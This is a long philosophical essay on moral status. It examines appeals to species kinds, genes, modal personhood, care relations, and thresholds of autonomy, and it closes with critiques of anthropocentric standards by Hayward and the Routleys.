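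McMahan objects that a trait can be typical of a species without being part of every member's nature. He illustrates this with the doctrine of original sin. Suppose all humans are born sinful and deserve punishment for it, except for one woman whom God made without sin. If typical traits settled what individuals deserve, she would deserve the punishment too. Most people would think a just God should consider whether she was actually sinful. A defender could say that we should share the benefits of belonging to a kind but not its burdens. That would be generous, but it wouldn't show that Ella's nature entitles her to a higher status, which is what the theory was meant to show.

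The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains a further problem raised by McMahan's enhanced chimpanzees, which he calls Superchimps. If Superchimps came to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees, the typical chimpanzee would be able to reason, and the ordinary ones would rise in status although nothing about them had changed. Defenders can avoid this by denying that the norm for a species is an average. On this view, humans would still be a rational species even if a disease left most of us unable to reason.

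This reply doesn't help if the Superchimps interbreed and become a separate species. One of them might then be born with a brain defect that leaves her with exactly the mind of an ordinary chimpanzee. She would have a much higher moral status than the ordinary chimpanzee because she would belong to a rational species and it would not. It is hard to believe that species membership could make so much difference when the two animals are otherwise alike.

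Some philosophers answer that the impaired Superchimp has suffered a misfortune, as Ella has, while the ordinary chimpanzee has lost nothing. McMahan doubts this too, because he thinks we should judge how well off an individual is by the life that was possible for that individual. But even if Ella is unfortunate, this doesn't explain her moral status, because misfortune gives us a reason to help someone who already matters. A tree stunted by lightning has missed the usual growth of its kind, but few people think this gives it rights.

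We have ordinary reasons to treat people according to what is typical of their group. We let people vote at eighteen without testing their judgement, because tests would be expensive and officials would abuse them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a similar policy for moral status, which is to presume that every human being has full status and let no evidence overturn that presumption. People tend to underestimate those with cognitive disabilities, and the results can be terrible. A disabled person may also develop abilities she would otherwise lack when others talk, smile and gesture to her as they would to anyone else.

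This seems a very good policy. But the worry about mistakes would disappear if doctors could tell exactly what each person could do. That worry is a reason to treat Ella as if she had full moral status, but it doesn't show that she has it.

### Whether this is speciesism

Defenders of the appeal to kinds can say that their view does not favour humans. If Martians were a rational species, a Martian who could not reason would have the same status as Ella, and each species would have to respect the impaired members of the other. This is an advantage over the view that humans matter because they are human.

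But speciesism does not have to favour our own species. *Against “Humanism”* counts as speciesist any view on which being a person depends even partly on belonging to "a particular species or group of species", and rational species are such a group. The two chimpanzees also differ in status only because of their species, which is speciesism in the ordinary sense. Lee and George could reply that the difference lies in the animals themselves, because the impaired Superchimp has a rational nature and the ordinary chimpanzee doesn't. They would then have to say what this nature consists of, apart from belonging to the species.

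### Genes and what might have been

Liao (2010) argues in *The basis of human moral status* that a being has rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, and that this criterion can cover all human beings without speciesism. The genetic basis is a physical attribute of the individual, and a member of any species could have it. It also differs from the potential to become a moral agent. Someone whose brain was damaged before birth may have no prospect of becoming one, but she still has the genes that would have made her one.

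This view is attractive because it bases Ella's moral status on something in Ella herself. But whether it covers her depends on the cause of her condition. She has the genetic basis for moral agency if an infection damaged her brain in the womb, but perhaps not if she was born without a gene that the brain needs. Two infants could then have the same feelings, abilities and future, yet differ in moral status because of a difference in their DNA that will never affect how their lives go. The view also gives full moral status to almost every human embryo, which many people would find hard to accept.

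Liao could try to draw the line so that Ella qualifies whatever the cause of her condition. But if her genes are enough even though they could never produce a moral agent, they seem to count because they are human genes. Grau (2010) thinks Liao would do better to say openly that human beings have rights because they belong to the human species.

It is also unclear why the genes should matter. Genes for reasoning are interesting because of the reasoning they make possible. Kito has a high status because he can reason, and his status would be the same if the scientists had given him that ability with an implant instead of changing his genes.

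Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, suggests that most people hold a view he calls modal personism, rather than speciesism. Kagan defines a person as someone who is self-conscious and at least minimally rational. A modal person is a being that is not a person and can't become one, but could have been one. Kagan proposes that a modal person's interests count for more than the similar interests of an animal with a similar mind, although he is not confident that anyone can adequately defend this.

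The proposal fits the way many people feel about Ella. Things could easily have gone differently for her, and her parents may think every day about the person she might have been. Nobody thinks this way about an ordinary rabbit. The proposal also isn't limited to humans, since a Martian or a Superchimp whose brain developed abnormally could have been a person too.

But the genetic cases are difficult for Kagan too. Suppose Ella's condition comes from her genes, and a baby without those genes would have been a different baby. Then Ella could not have been a person. McMahan reports that Kagan's own reaction is to deny that such an infant has a higher status than an animal with a similar mind.

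McMahan thinks there are very few modal persons. He believes that each of us is essentially a conscious mind, so nothing that existed before consciousness began was one of us. In most people with severe congenital disabilities, the damage happens before consciousness begins. If McMahan is right, the mind that later appears never had a chance to become a person, so it could not have been one. Many philosophers reject this account of what we are, but Kagan's view seems to need some account that avoids this result.

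McMahan's objection about healthy newborns doesn't depend on his theory of identity. A healthy newborn is not a modal person by Kagan's definition, because she can still become a person. An infant who lost that possibility through an injury at birth is a modal person. This infant's interests would therefore count for more than the healthy infant's, which is very hard to believe. Kagan considers widening the definition to include potential persons, and suggests that a being might count for more the closer it came to being a person. But then a fetus shortly before birth might count for more than a severely disabled adult, and the dog that scientists could turn into a person would be a modal person.

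Kagan also needs to answer DeGrazia's simpler question of why bad luck should give anyone moral status. Someone whose lottery ticket was one digit away from winning could have been rich, but she can't spend the money she nearly won. Kagan's view may explain why we feel sorry for Ella and see her life as sad, but it doesn't explain why her pain should matter more than the equal pain of another being.

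### Seeing someone as a fellow human

These replies all depend on finding some fact about Ella that could justify her status. In *Eating Meat and Eating People*, Diamond (1978) thinks this is the wrong place to start. She is a vegetarian, but she thinks Singer and Regan give a distorted picture of how people matter to one another.

Her main example is that we don't eat our dead. If someone dies in a car accident, the flesh might be good to eat, and nobody would have to kill or hurt anyone to get it. Distress at the thought that others might eat us can't be the basic explanation, because that distress comes from what it is to eat a person. Similarly, parents hold a funeral for a baby who lived for two days but not for a puppy, although the baby's capacities were no greater.

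Diamond thinks such practices help form our idea of a human being. We learn what a human being is by naming people, mourning them, and sitting at a table with them to eat animals. We don't discover that humans have certain capacities and then infer that we shouldn't eat them. In Dickens's *Hard Times*, the schoolmaster Gradgrind calls a pupil "Girl number twenty". Diamond says he fails to see that a human being is someone to name, not number, and that this is not like cheating the girl out of an inheritance.

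On this view, we don't need to find a hidden capacity in Ella or imagine how she might have turned out. Her parents name her and hold her, and if she died they would bury her. In a later essay that McMahan discusses, Diamond says we can see a severely disabled person as having "a human fate, as much as anyone else's".

Diamond thinks that we can also extend some of our ways of seeing people to animals, and that this can give us reasons to treat them better. People let pets into the house and talk to them, for example, and Robert Burns called a mouse his "fellow mortal". But she doubts that an argument could move someone who had no such response to animals.

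One objection is that children in a slave society also learn who is a master and who is a slave from who sits at the table and who serves. Diamond answers that slaveholders still know that slaves are human. A hard-headed slaveholder might think a neighbour foolish for freeing his slaves on his deathbed, but would think him mad if he freed his cows. Slavery denies slaves part of what everyone recognises as a way of treating people, so a critic of slavery can appeal to something slaveholders already understand.

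This is a better answer than Diamond's opponents usually allow, but it helps only people whom a society already sees as human in some way. McMahan points out that many earlier societies saw no more reason to respect the corpses of other tribes than those of animals. We think they were mistaken, not just that their concept differed from ours. He also notes that people can sensibly discuss whether it would be wrong to eat a small piece of a corpse if it greatly lengthened life, which they couldn't do if our concept of a human being settled the question.

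McMahan also asks what it means to have a human life to lead. Diamond says that this is not a matter of biology and that someone who lacks reason can still have such a life. But McMahan's dog lacks reason too, and he can't see what an equally limited human has that the dog lacks, apart from biology. Diamond's examples show that people matter to us in ways that a list of capacities leaves out, but not that we are right to give so much less to an animal with a similar mind.

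### Care and encounter

Relationships of care are central to Kittay's account. Every infant needs someone to feed and protect them to survive, and everyone is some mother's child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she takes being someone's child to be sufficient for full moral status. Being someone's child does not depend on intelligence, so on this view Ella has the same full moral status as any philosopher.

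Kittay also says that the comparison with animals leaves out the form of life humans share, which includes hopes, fears, activities and ways of knowing one another. McMahan quotes this passage and replies that some humans can take little part in this life, while some dogs take a large part in it. He describes the philosopher George Pitcher, who wrote a memoir about two dogs that he and his partner loved like children. A guide dog has a responsible job. If taking part in this life is what matters, these dogs may have a stronger claim than an infant who can't respond to anyone.

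The reply is weaker against Kittay's claim about children, because Pitcher's dogs were not anyone's children in her sense. But a parent's special reasons are not reasons for a stranger, so we can fairly ask why the family relationship should matter to everyone else.

David Gunkel, who writes about the moral status of robots, puts the relation first in a more general way. People usually decide what a being is and then work out what they owe it. Gunkel thinks that philosophers have never agreed on which property matters or how to detect it in other minds, and that those who set the test have power over those who must pass it. Following Emmanuel Levinas, he holds that we meet others and have to respond to them before we know what they are, and that their moral status depends on this encounter rather than on their inner properties.

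Gunkel is right that we often have to act before we know what another being can feel or think. A driver who sees a shape in the road should brake before finding out what it is, because it might be a child or an animal that she could hurt. If it turns out to be a plastic bag, she can relax. But uncertainty about a thing's properties is a reason for caution only because those properties matter.

### Those outside the relation

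If moral status depends on a relationship, people who lack the relationship seem to lose their protection. Suppose Ella's parents die and nobody else wants her. She is in greater need than before, and it would be absurd if this gave her a weaker claim. McMahan makes a similar point about the disabled people whom earlier generations hid away in dismal institutions. If people got their status from our practices of recognising them, those disabled people had a lower status at the time, and neglecting them was less wrong than it seems.

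Kittay can answer that Ella is still someone's child when her parents are dead, because the relation does not depend on whether anyone currently loves her. This covers the case of an orphan, but it moves the explanation from care to the fact that she was born to someone. Gunkel can similarly say that others make a claim on us even when we ignore them. He then needs to say which beings make such a claim, which is hard to do without mentioning what they are like.

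Another answer is that strangers should protect Ella out of respect for the people who love her. This is a real reason, but it is much like the reason not to harm a neighbour's cat, and it would not protect an orphan.

Scanlon extends the relation to the whole species. He thinks that being "of human born" gives other humans a strong reason to treat Ella as one of them, and that we should ask what a trustee could reasonably object to on her behalf. Bernard Williams also defended a loyalty to fellow humans. This relation includes every human but would exclude intelligent Martians, who would have reason to spare Ella only for the sake of humans who cared about her. Yet most of us think that torturing Ella would wrong her whoever did it. McMahan also doubts that shared species gives even humans a reason to treat Ella as one of them, because it is a purely biological tie, like shared race, and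 not a personal one like parenthood.

Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum avoid the problem of outsiders by basing status on the capacity to take part in a certain kind of relationship. They compare a baby to a beginner at the piano, who is already playing in an incomplete way when she picks out notes, because she is learning to play. They think that a baby who smiles back at a parent in a game of taking turns is following a rule in a similarly incomplete way, because the parent is raising her to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the capacity for this kind of relationship to the capacity to play squash, which a person keeps even when nobody is around to play with her. On this view, an abandoned baby therefore keeps her status, and Martians have to respect it.

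The account can include many people who will never reason, since their carers can still be guided by the aim of helping them learn to reason. It leaves out humans who can't join in even the simplest game, and Jaworska and Tannenbaum don't claim that it gives everyone else full moral status. It also has trouble explaining why a dog who learns to take turns doesn't qualify. They answer that a human being, unlike a dog, can't flourish fully without reasoning. But a child who will never reason may be as happy as the dog, and we can say she falls short of flourishing only by judging her life against what is typical of other humans.

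## Thresholds and degrees

Autonomy, the ability to set goals and choose between them for reasons, comes in degrees and develops gradually. This would be a problem even if philosophers agreed that autonomy is the capacity that matters. A girl of two can insist on the red cup, at six she can save her pocket money for a bicycle, and at thirty she can leave a career she no longer believes in. If full moral status requires a certain degree of autonomy, she lacks that status when she is only slightly less autonomous than the threshold requires. It is hard to see what could justify putting the threshold there and not a little lower.

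Giacomo Floris and Dick Timmer give the most careful statement of this threshold objection in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025). According to the objection, some degree x of the relevant property is enough for moral status, but a slightly lower degree, x − 1, is not. Nothing explains this difference, so the threshold is arbitrary. Floris and Timmer think the objection is sound and that theories of moral status need thresholds anyway. They conclude that much less should depend on which side of a threshold a being falls.

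### Differences above the line

A second objection concerns people who are all above the threshold. Arneson imagines a theory on which height determines moral status and beings over six feet tall have the highest status. Even if there were an excellent reason to draw the line at six feet rather than five feet eleven, we could still ask why someone who is seven feet tall doesn't outrank someone who only just qualifies, given that status is supposed to depend on height.

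This is the objection from variation, and it needs its own answer, because a good reason for putting the line at six feet would not address it. The objection would not apply to a theory on which status rose with every extra inch, but that theory would rank tall people above short ones.

McMahan raises two objections to the view that all wrongful killings of persons are equally wrong, regardless of the victim's intelligence. He asks how, if the view applies to anyone with a certain level of psychological capacity, further development of the same capacity could be entirely irrelevant. He also points out that each of us began life below that level and that our minds developed gradually, so it is implausible that each of us suddenly became everyone else's equal.

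The capacities of humans and animals also overlap, so no threshold neatly separates the two groups. McMahan thinks a threshold low enough to include very young children should also include some animals, such as chimpanzees.

Arneson presses the objection from variation with an unpleasant example. Someone might think that the most perceptive saints outrank the most brutal and unreflective villains by as much as persons outrank beings who fall just short of being persons. Arneson asks what mistake this person is making and doesn't find an answer.

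Most people seem to care about some differences of this kind. McMahan asks students to choose between saving a virtuous person and saving an unrepentant murderer who has already been punished and is no longer dangerous. They all choose the virtuous person. But this is a judgement about character and deeds, and it does not support ranking people by their mental abilities, which McMahan finds profoundly counterintuitive.

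### Vague or arbitrary

The usual reply to the threshold objection is that the line is vague rather than arbitrary, and that this vagueness is harmless. Allen Buchanan, for example, bases moral status on the capacity to hold one another accountable by giving and heeding reasons. He admits that this capacity may have "a fuzzy lower boundary", but points out that some individuals clearly have it. Ian Carter and Thomas Christiano give similar replies.

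Floris and Timmer distinguish arbitrary thresholds from vague ones. A threshold is arbitrary if we lack sufficient justification for putting it at one degree rather than another. It is vague if there is a fact about whether some degrees of the property are enough, but no such fact about others. Vagueness in this sense would remain even if we knew everything about the beings in question, so it isn't ignorance.

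The voting age shows why the reply is attractive. Three is clearly too young to vote and thirty is needlessly old. With some thought we can narrow the range to between sixteen and twenty-one, and then we have to pick an age. If moral status is like this, we can keep our theory and treat the few borderline beings as if they had the status, to avoid possibly wronging them. Floris and Timmer think that if the threshold is arbitrary, this caution isn't enough and we have to change the theory.

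Floris and Timmer have two arguments against the reply. The first is that a grey area has edges of its own. Suppose autonomy below 4 on some scale is clearly too little, autonomy above 6 is clearly enough, and the degrees between them are indeterminate. We can then ask why the grey area begins at 4 and not at 3.9. They say there must be such cut-off points, since otherwise the grey area would cover the whole scale.

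This doesn't seem to follow. On a paint chart that runs from red to yellow in hundreds of tiny steps, some shades in the middle are neither clearly red nor clearly not red. Nobody can point to the first shade that isn't clearly red, because "clearly red" is vague too, but the shade at the red end is still plainly red. The argument that the grey area must either have a sharp edge or cover everything uses the same reasoning as the ancient paradox of the heap, in which one grain never makes the difference between a heap and something smaller, so a single grain must be a heap. Philosophers disagree about where that reasoning goes wrong, but hardly any accept its conclusion. If it did show that moral status has arbitrary edges, it would show the same about being tall, and Floris and Timmer agree that we can confidently call the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal tall.

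Their second argument is that vagueness matters little when a parent tells a child to play outside until it gets dark, but matters more when it affects whether someone may kill a being for the benefit of others. This is true, but we accept vague boundaries in serious matters too. A surgeon may sometimes operate on a patient who objects if the patient is confused, but not if the patient is competent. We treat competence as important here even though it has no precise beginning.

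The real problem is the lack of proportion. Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, objects that a theory with such a line ties a momentous difference in moral status to an insignificant difference between two beings. A wider grey area would help because, as Arneson notes, its edges could be so far apart that the difference between a being at the bottom and one at the top is undeniably important. But widening it makes the objection from variation harder to answer. If the three points between 3 and 6 separate non-persons from persons, defenders of the threshold have to explain why the three points between 6 and 9 make no difference.

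McMahan suggests filling the gap with an intermediate status. On this account, beings below a lower line are conscious but clearly lack self-consciousness, reason and autonomy, and we may trade off their interests against one another. Beings above a higher line clearly have all these capacities, and they are equals with the strongest protection. Between the lines, protection grows with capacity. The benefits needed to justify sacrificing a being just above the lower line are only slightly greater than for one below it, whereas a being just below the higher line has almost as much protection as a person. A child therefore gains protection gradually, and the last increase that makes the child our equal is small.

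An intermediate status is much more plausible than a sudden leap, although it gives very young children a lower status than adults. Ebert argues that it doesn't solve the problem in the end, and McMahan also sees a difficulty at the higher line. If that line means anything, it should prevent us from sacrificing a person for beings below it. But then we couldn't sacrifice someone barely above it to save a million beings barely below it, even though their minds were almost alike.

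### Properties that don't come in degrees

Another response is to base moral status on a property that a being either has or lacks. In the best-known proposal, John Rawls argued that people are equals because they have moral personality, which consists of the capacities for a conception of the good and for a sense of justice. Both capacities vary from person to person, but Rawls held that it matters only whether someone has them to a minimum degree. This is a range property, which everyone above the minimum has equally, just as a village a mile inside the French border is as much in France as Paris is.

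A range property gives equality a clear structure, but it still needs a threshold. Arneson observes that Rawls never tries to say where it lies. Floris and Timmer add that calling the property all-or-nothing doesn't solve the problem, because whether a being has it depends on capacities that come in degrees. We can ask why this much of a sense of justice puts someone in the range when slightly less would not.

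A defender might answer that sharp lines on continuous scales are common. Water cools gradually but freezes at 0°C, an aircraft breaks the sound barrier at a particular speed, and a student with 40 per cent may pass an exam that a student with 39 per cent fails. Floris and Timmer reply that something explains where the line is in each of these cases. Physical laws explain the freezing point of water, and the rules of the exam explain the pass mark. No law of nature explains how much autonomy is enough for moral status. A social convention could fix the amount, but it might merely reflect the prejudices of those who made it.

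Freezing is a rather demanding comparison, though. Butter softens gradually as it warms, and no law of nature sets the temperature at which it becomes soft. Yet butter from the freezer is hard, and butter left in the sun is soft. Fluency in French, health and adulthood are similar. The lack of a law therefore shows only that autonomy has no sharp beginning, which those who appeal to vagueness already accept. There may still be a fact about who is autonomous.

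In another way, the comparison makes thresholds seem easier to justify than they are. Suppose psychologists found that children's ability to weigh reasons increases sharply at a certain age, much as water suddenly freezes. That age would be a natural place to draw a line, but we would still need a reason to think that the increase made a great moral difference. A sudden change can be morally irrelevant, as when an aircraft breaks the sound barrier and its passengers' rights stay the same.

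Other properties may be all-or-nothing without depending on a property that comes in degrees. Harry Frankfurt distinguished persons from other agents by their second-order volitions, which are desires about which of their own desires should move them to act. A smoker who craves a cigarette but doesn't want to act on that craving has one. It seems that a being either has such volitions or doesn't. Arneson replies by imagining two subspecies of deer. When a deer of the first subspecies is in heat, it feels a passing revulsion at its ordinary wish to graze and wills that wish to stop. It doesn't reflect on this, and nothing comes of it. Deer of the second subspecies are otherwise identical but never have this feeling. It would be absurd to call only the first kind persons. Arneson also imagines intelligent aliens who reason carefully about what is good and almost always act on their conclusions,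 so they never need to form desires about their desires. Lacking second-order volitions wouldn't seem to lower their status.

Arneson's examples suggest that properties simple enough to be all-or-nothing tend to matter too little to ground moral value, while those that plausibly matter enough, such as the ability to reason well about what to do, come in degrees.

Being alive is perhaps a better candidate. The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor holds that every living thing has moral status because it is a "teleological center of life" that pursues its own good. Floris and Timmer reply that being such a centre depends on simpler abilities, including maintaining oneself and adapting to change. Taylor also mentions reproduction, and Floris and Timmer see no principled reason to include or exclude it. But this looks more like an ordinary disagreement about what matters in living things. A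 mule can't reproduce, and one could easily argue that this doesn't affect whether it has a good of its own.

Ebert agrees that full and equal status needs an all-or-nothing property that isn't really a threshold on some scale, and tentatively suggests the capacity for phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. Floris and Timmer allow that simpler properties might "click" together to produce something as basic as consciousness, but they think this is much less likely for autonomy or reason. This leaves open whether consciousness is all-or-nothing. If it is, and full status depends on it, then every conscious animal is our equal, a conclusion most defenders of human equality did not intend.

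### Any degree of autonomy

Shelly Kagan thinks that any sharp cut-off is unjustified. He suggests that a being with any autonomy at all has some rights that we must respect even when violating them would do more good, and that these rights are stronger the more autonomous the being is.

This avoids having to say how much autonomy is enough. It also has a natural explanation, because we can only respect the choices of beings that make choices. Floris and Timmer accept this but think the objection also applies to the abilities that autonomy depends on. To choose between options, a being must be able to take in, understand and remember information, and all of these abilities come in degrees. We have no principled account of how much of them a being needs to have any autonomy at all.

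The point at which autonomy begins may be arbitrary, but this is only a small problem for Kagan, because on his view a being with very little autonomy has very little protection. If we put the starting point slightly too high, we deprive a few simple creatures of very weak rights. Floris and Timmer think arbitrary lines are acceptable where differences in status are small, so this one shouldn't trouble them much.

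Their other criticism is more serious. If rights grow steadily stronger with autonomy, more autonomous people have stronger rights. If the increase tapers off at higher levels, this inequality shrinks but never disappears. The only way to make everyone equal is to say that any autonomy at all brings the same status. Floris and Timmer object to this with Arneson's example of a creature that forms only three goals in its life, one every ten years, and each time the goal is to have lunch now. If any autonomy were enough, this creature would be our moral equal, which few people would accept.

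In the end Kagan favours a few broad levels of moral status, for practical reasons. Floris and Timmer object that this brings thresholds back. But we tolerate some arbitrariness in practical rules, such as the voting age, so this is not a serious problem. A greater worry is that human equality would then also be only a convenient rule. Arneson, who considers a similar proposal, doubts that this is all most people mean by human equality.

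### A smaller step

Floris and Timmer keep the threshold but reduce its importance. They imagine one scale for the relevant capacity and another for moral status, meaning the weight of a being's interests. The threshold is at 5. A dolphin has the capacity to degree 4, and a three-year-old child to degree 6.

On the strong discontinuity view, the dolphin's status is 4 and the child's is 10, so the same harm counts two and a half times as much when it happens to the child. But nobody can give a principled reason for putting the threshold at 5. If it were at 4, the dolphin's status would rise by six points to 10, although nothing about the dolphin would have changed.

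They defend an alternative, the moderate discontinuity view, on which beings just above and just below the threshold differ only moderately in status. Beings on opposite sides can still differ greatly in status, but only because they are far apart in capacity. In some versions of this view everyone above the threshold has equal status, while in another status keeps rising with capacity. The table gives the status of three beings on the strong view and on two moderate ones, using illustrative figures for the moderate views.

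| Being | Capacity | Strong view | Moderate view with equality above the line | Moderate view without equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Three-year-old | 6 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Typical adult | 10 | 10 | 7 | 11 |

If no reason supports putting the line at 5, it is unclear why crossing it should make even a moderate difference, though it makes sense to worry less about an unjustified line when less depends on it. One version of the view avoids this problem because status rises steadily up to the threshold and then stays level, without a jump.

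The word "moderate" is also rather loose. Floris and Timmer say that on a moderate view the child's interests might count twice as much as the dolphin's, which is not much less than the two and a half times in their example of the strong view.

### Equality or superiority

Many defenders of human equality believe that all persons have equal moral status and that this status is far higher than any animal's. Floris and Timmer argue that these beliefs conflict. Since the child is just above the line and the dolphin just below it, the child's interests can count only moderately more than the dolphin's. If adults and children are equals, the same is true of adults' interests. We could avoid this by raising the status of adults, as in the last column of the table, but then a three-year-old would count for less than an adult. Hardly anyone accepts that, so Floris and Timmer conclude that we should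 give up the belief that our status is far higher than any animal's. We then couldn't justify harming dolphins or apes for entertainment or for modest medical improvements, and protecting their habitats could sometimes outweigh important human interests, such as the expansion of commercial farming.

The argument supports a narrower claim than its conclusion suggests. A mouse might have the capacity only to degree 1 and have a status of 1. On the moderate view with equality, everyone above the threshold has a status of 7, so a person's interests would count seven times as much as a mouse's. Human equality is therefore compatible with humans having a much higher status than most animals. The conflict arises only for animals close to the threshold.

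A defender of superiority could raise the threshold to 9 so that these animals are no longer near it. Adults could then have a far higher status than dolphins, but the three-year-old would be well below the threshold. Someone might answer that children are our equals for a different reason, such as their potential, and the argument does assume that a child's status depends only on what she can do now. But an appeal to potential doesn't cover people like Ella, who will never develop further.

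All of this also depends on whether the arbitrariness of the line limits the size of the step. If the line is only vague, as the paint chart suggests, Floris and Timmer's stated reason for the limit is weaker than they think. Ebert's complaint about proportion is a better reason for the limit. The dolphin and the child are nearly alike in the respect that is supposed to matter, so a huge difference in their status would be implausible however we arrived at the number 5.

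### Refusing to rank

Carter defends equality differently, by appealing to what he calls opacity respect. Once people have the minimum capacities for agency, we respect them by treating them as opaque, which means not looking into how much of those capacities each person has. Ruth the chemist and Tom the gardener, for example, are in equal pain. A doctor who asked for their school reports before deciding whose pain counted for more would insult them both, even though the reports would favour Ruth.

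If Carter is right, we can answer the objection from variation by accepting that people above the threshold differ, but holding that we have a moral reason to disregard those differences. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, stresses that focusing on the range property doesn't mean denying that people's underlying capacities vary. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, similarly appeals to a moral attitude that we owe to human beings to explain why the variations don't matter.

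*Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (Carter 2019) sets out two ways to require opacity respect without forbidding teachers to mark essays or employers to interview applicants. The duty to treat people as opaque might apply only to the state. Or it might also apply to individuals, but only for one another's basic capacities as agents, while the state must also ignore certain less basic ones. Either way, a teacher can give a pupil a low mark for long division without judging how much the pupil matters.

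It is harder to say why we should treat people as opaque. If the reason is that ranking them is insulting, this shows that we should act as if they were equals, but perhaps not that they are. Arneson makes a similar point about Kant's remark that we can never be sure of anyone's inner motives. Our ignorance may be a reason to treat people alike, but it doesn't settle whether they have the same status.

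Carter can reply that there is no hidden ranking for us to get wrong. In his view, people construct moral or political status, and they ought to make it depend on the range property. Citizenship is similar in that someone who knows the constitution by heart is no more a citizen than someone who has never read it, and nobody thinks this equal status hides a true ranking of citizens. This is a good reply, but a society could also construct a status that put some people above others. To explain why it shouldn't, Carter needs a reason that doesn't depend on what people have constructed, and the most obvious one is that every person already matters enough for ranking them to be wrong.

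Opacity respect also helps much less with the threshold itself. Before we can treat a being as opaque, somebody has to find out whether it has reached the minimum. A child or an enhanced chimpanzee near the threshold would have to undergo the kind of inspection that everyone above it is spared. Carter might say that only beings who understand what a ranking is can be insulted by one, which would explain why we may compare dolphins with mice, but a three-year-old doesn't understand what a ranking is either. And even if it is wrong to rank Ruth above Tom, we still don't know how much more either of them should count than a dolphin.

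## What makes a standard human-centred

Most of the scales of capacity that philosophers have taken seriously put humans at the top, as does the one Floris and Timmer use for their dolphin, and humans drew up all of them. Critics find this suspicious and call theories that appeal to reason or intelligence anthropocentric, or human-centred.

Tim Hayward, a political theorist, observes that "human-centred" sounds like a criticism because of a comparison with selfishness. It is wrong for one person to be self-centred, so it seems wrong for people as a group to be human-centred. But Hayward thinks critics seldom say clearly enough what the fault is, and that it can't simply be human-centredness. He has a point, because people use the word for at least four complaints, and one of them applies to every theory anyone has proposed.

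### Four complaints

A critic who calls a standard human-centred may mean that only humans can meet it. This is true of a theory that requires human DNA for moral status, but not of Kant's. On his theory, a rational alien would have the same dignity as any human, and so would Kito, the enhanced chimpanzee. Perhaps only humans qualify on Earth now, but that is partly because our closest relatives died out. If the Neanderthals had survived, Kant's theory might have included them too.

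A critic may instead mean that people chose the standard because humans do well by it. Suppose a headmaster sets the scholarship exam in Latin because his son is good at Latin. Any child can enter and win, but he still chose the subject for a bad reason. Kant's theory could have this fault even though aliens could also meet its standard.

A standard may also be human-centred in how people measure the capacity. They may recognise self-awareness or intelligence only when it resembles their own. Dogs recognise one another largely by smell, so ignoring a mirror is poor evidence that a dog lacks a sense of itself. Plumwood (1998), in *Intentional Recognition and Reductive Rationality*, objects to placing all minds on a single spectrum of consciousness with humans as its fullest expression, because she thinks this hides the different kinds of minds. Even when a definition of intelligence mentions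 no particular species, people still have to find tests that are fair to all species.

Finally, a critic may call a standard human-centred because humans do the judging. This is true of every theory humans have held, including the theory that mosquitoes matter as much as people.

A theory can deserve one of these complaints and not the others. Suppose a philosopher bases moral status on the ability to feel pain, but decides which animals feel pain by whether they scream and grimace as people do. The theory is open to every species, and nobody chose pain because humans are especially good at feeling it. But the test is unfair to fish, which don't scream or grimace like people. A better test for pain would fix this without changing the theory. Someone who based moral status on colour vision would also be judging as a human, but their standard would favour pigeons over humans because pigeons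 have better colour vision.

### Judges and beneficiaries

It might seem that if humans do the judging, human interests must be the measure of everything. Richard and Val Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), reconstruct the reasoning behind this thought. Val Routley later took the name Plumwood, and both were environmental philosophers. Slightly simplified, the argument is this:

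1. What is valuable depends on what valuers prefer.
2. What valuers prefer depends on their own interests.
3. The valuers are humans.
4. So what is valuable depends on human interests.

The Routleys mainly reject premise 2. They compare the argument to a familiar one for egoism, which holds that people always do what they prefer, that their preferences always serve themselves, and that everyone is therefore selfish. Most philosophers think the egoist argument fails because people often prefer to do things that don't serve their interests, such as spending years campaigning to save a wilderness they never expect to see.

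A defender of premise 2 can say that she has an interest in knowing that the wilderness exists. But then "interest" covers anything a person values, and the conclusion is only that what is valuable depends on what valuers value, which does not favour humans. To reach a conclusion that does, the defender has to use "interest" in its ordinary sense of personal advantage, and in that sense premise 2 is false.

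Some people also think it makes no sense for anything except human interests to matter for its own sake. On this view, a forest matters only as a means to something people want. The Routleys reply that human interests must then matter as more than a means, since otherwise serving them would not make the forest valuable. Once we admit that one thing can matter for its own sake, it can't be incoherent to say that others do too. This leaves open whether forests do.

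So there is nothing wrong with humans doing the judging. A human can judge that an animal's pain matters whether or not relieving it benefits any human, just as a man without children can vote for higher spending on schools.

### What a human-only standard would need

The Routleys define "human chauvinism" as treating nonhumans much worse than humans without sufficient justification. The strong form holds that nonhumans matter only so far as they serve human interests. A weaker form gives nonhumans some importance but always puts humans first. The Routleys remark that if a lifeboat had one place left, the weaker form would require us to save Hitler rather than a wombat that had led a decent and kindly life.

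One could defend the strong form by defining "value" or "morality" so that they apply directly only to people. The Routleys answer that a club can't justify its membership rules by pointing out that they are the rules. The same move would let someone define morality so that it applies directly only to white men. It would also imply that stories about how we should treat intelligent aliens are nonsense, when they plainly make sense.

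A better defence would find some feature that humans have and that explains their special position. The Routleys say that such a feature must meet three conditions:

1. At least all properly functioning humans must have it, including infants and people from every kind of society.
2. No nonhuman may have it.
3. It must explain, without circularity, why people may use beings that lack it as mere instruments.

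They then consider more than thirty candidates and find that each fails at least one condition. The table gives their verdicts on a few.

| Feature | Do all properly functioning humans have it? | Do only humans have it? | Does it justify the difference in treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Yes | No | No |
| Consciousness | Yes | No | No |
| Using and learning language | No | No | No |
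| Self-awareness | No | Perhaps not | No |
| Making jokes | No | Yes | No |
| Being able to love | No | No | Yes |
| Moral responsibility | No | Yes | Yes |

Their main example is rationality. If it means doing logic and proving theorems, it leaves out many people. If it means solving problems and fitting actions to goals, many animals have it, perhaps more clearly than some humans do. They also ask why rationality, in either sense, should be the test and not skill at orienteering or mixing concrete. They point out that concrete is a more conspicuous feature of modern society than reason. They suspect that a privileged group is overvaluing what it does best.

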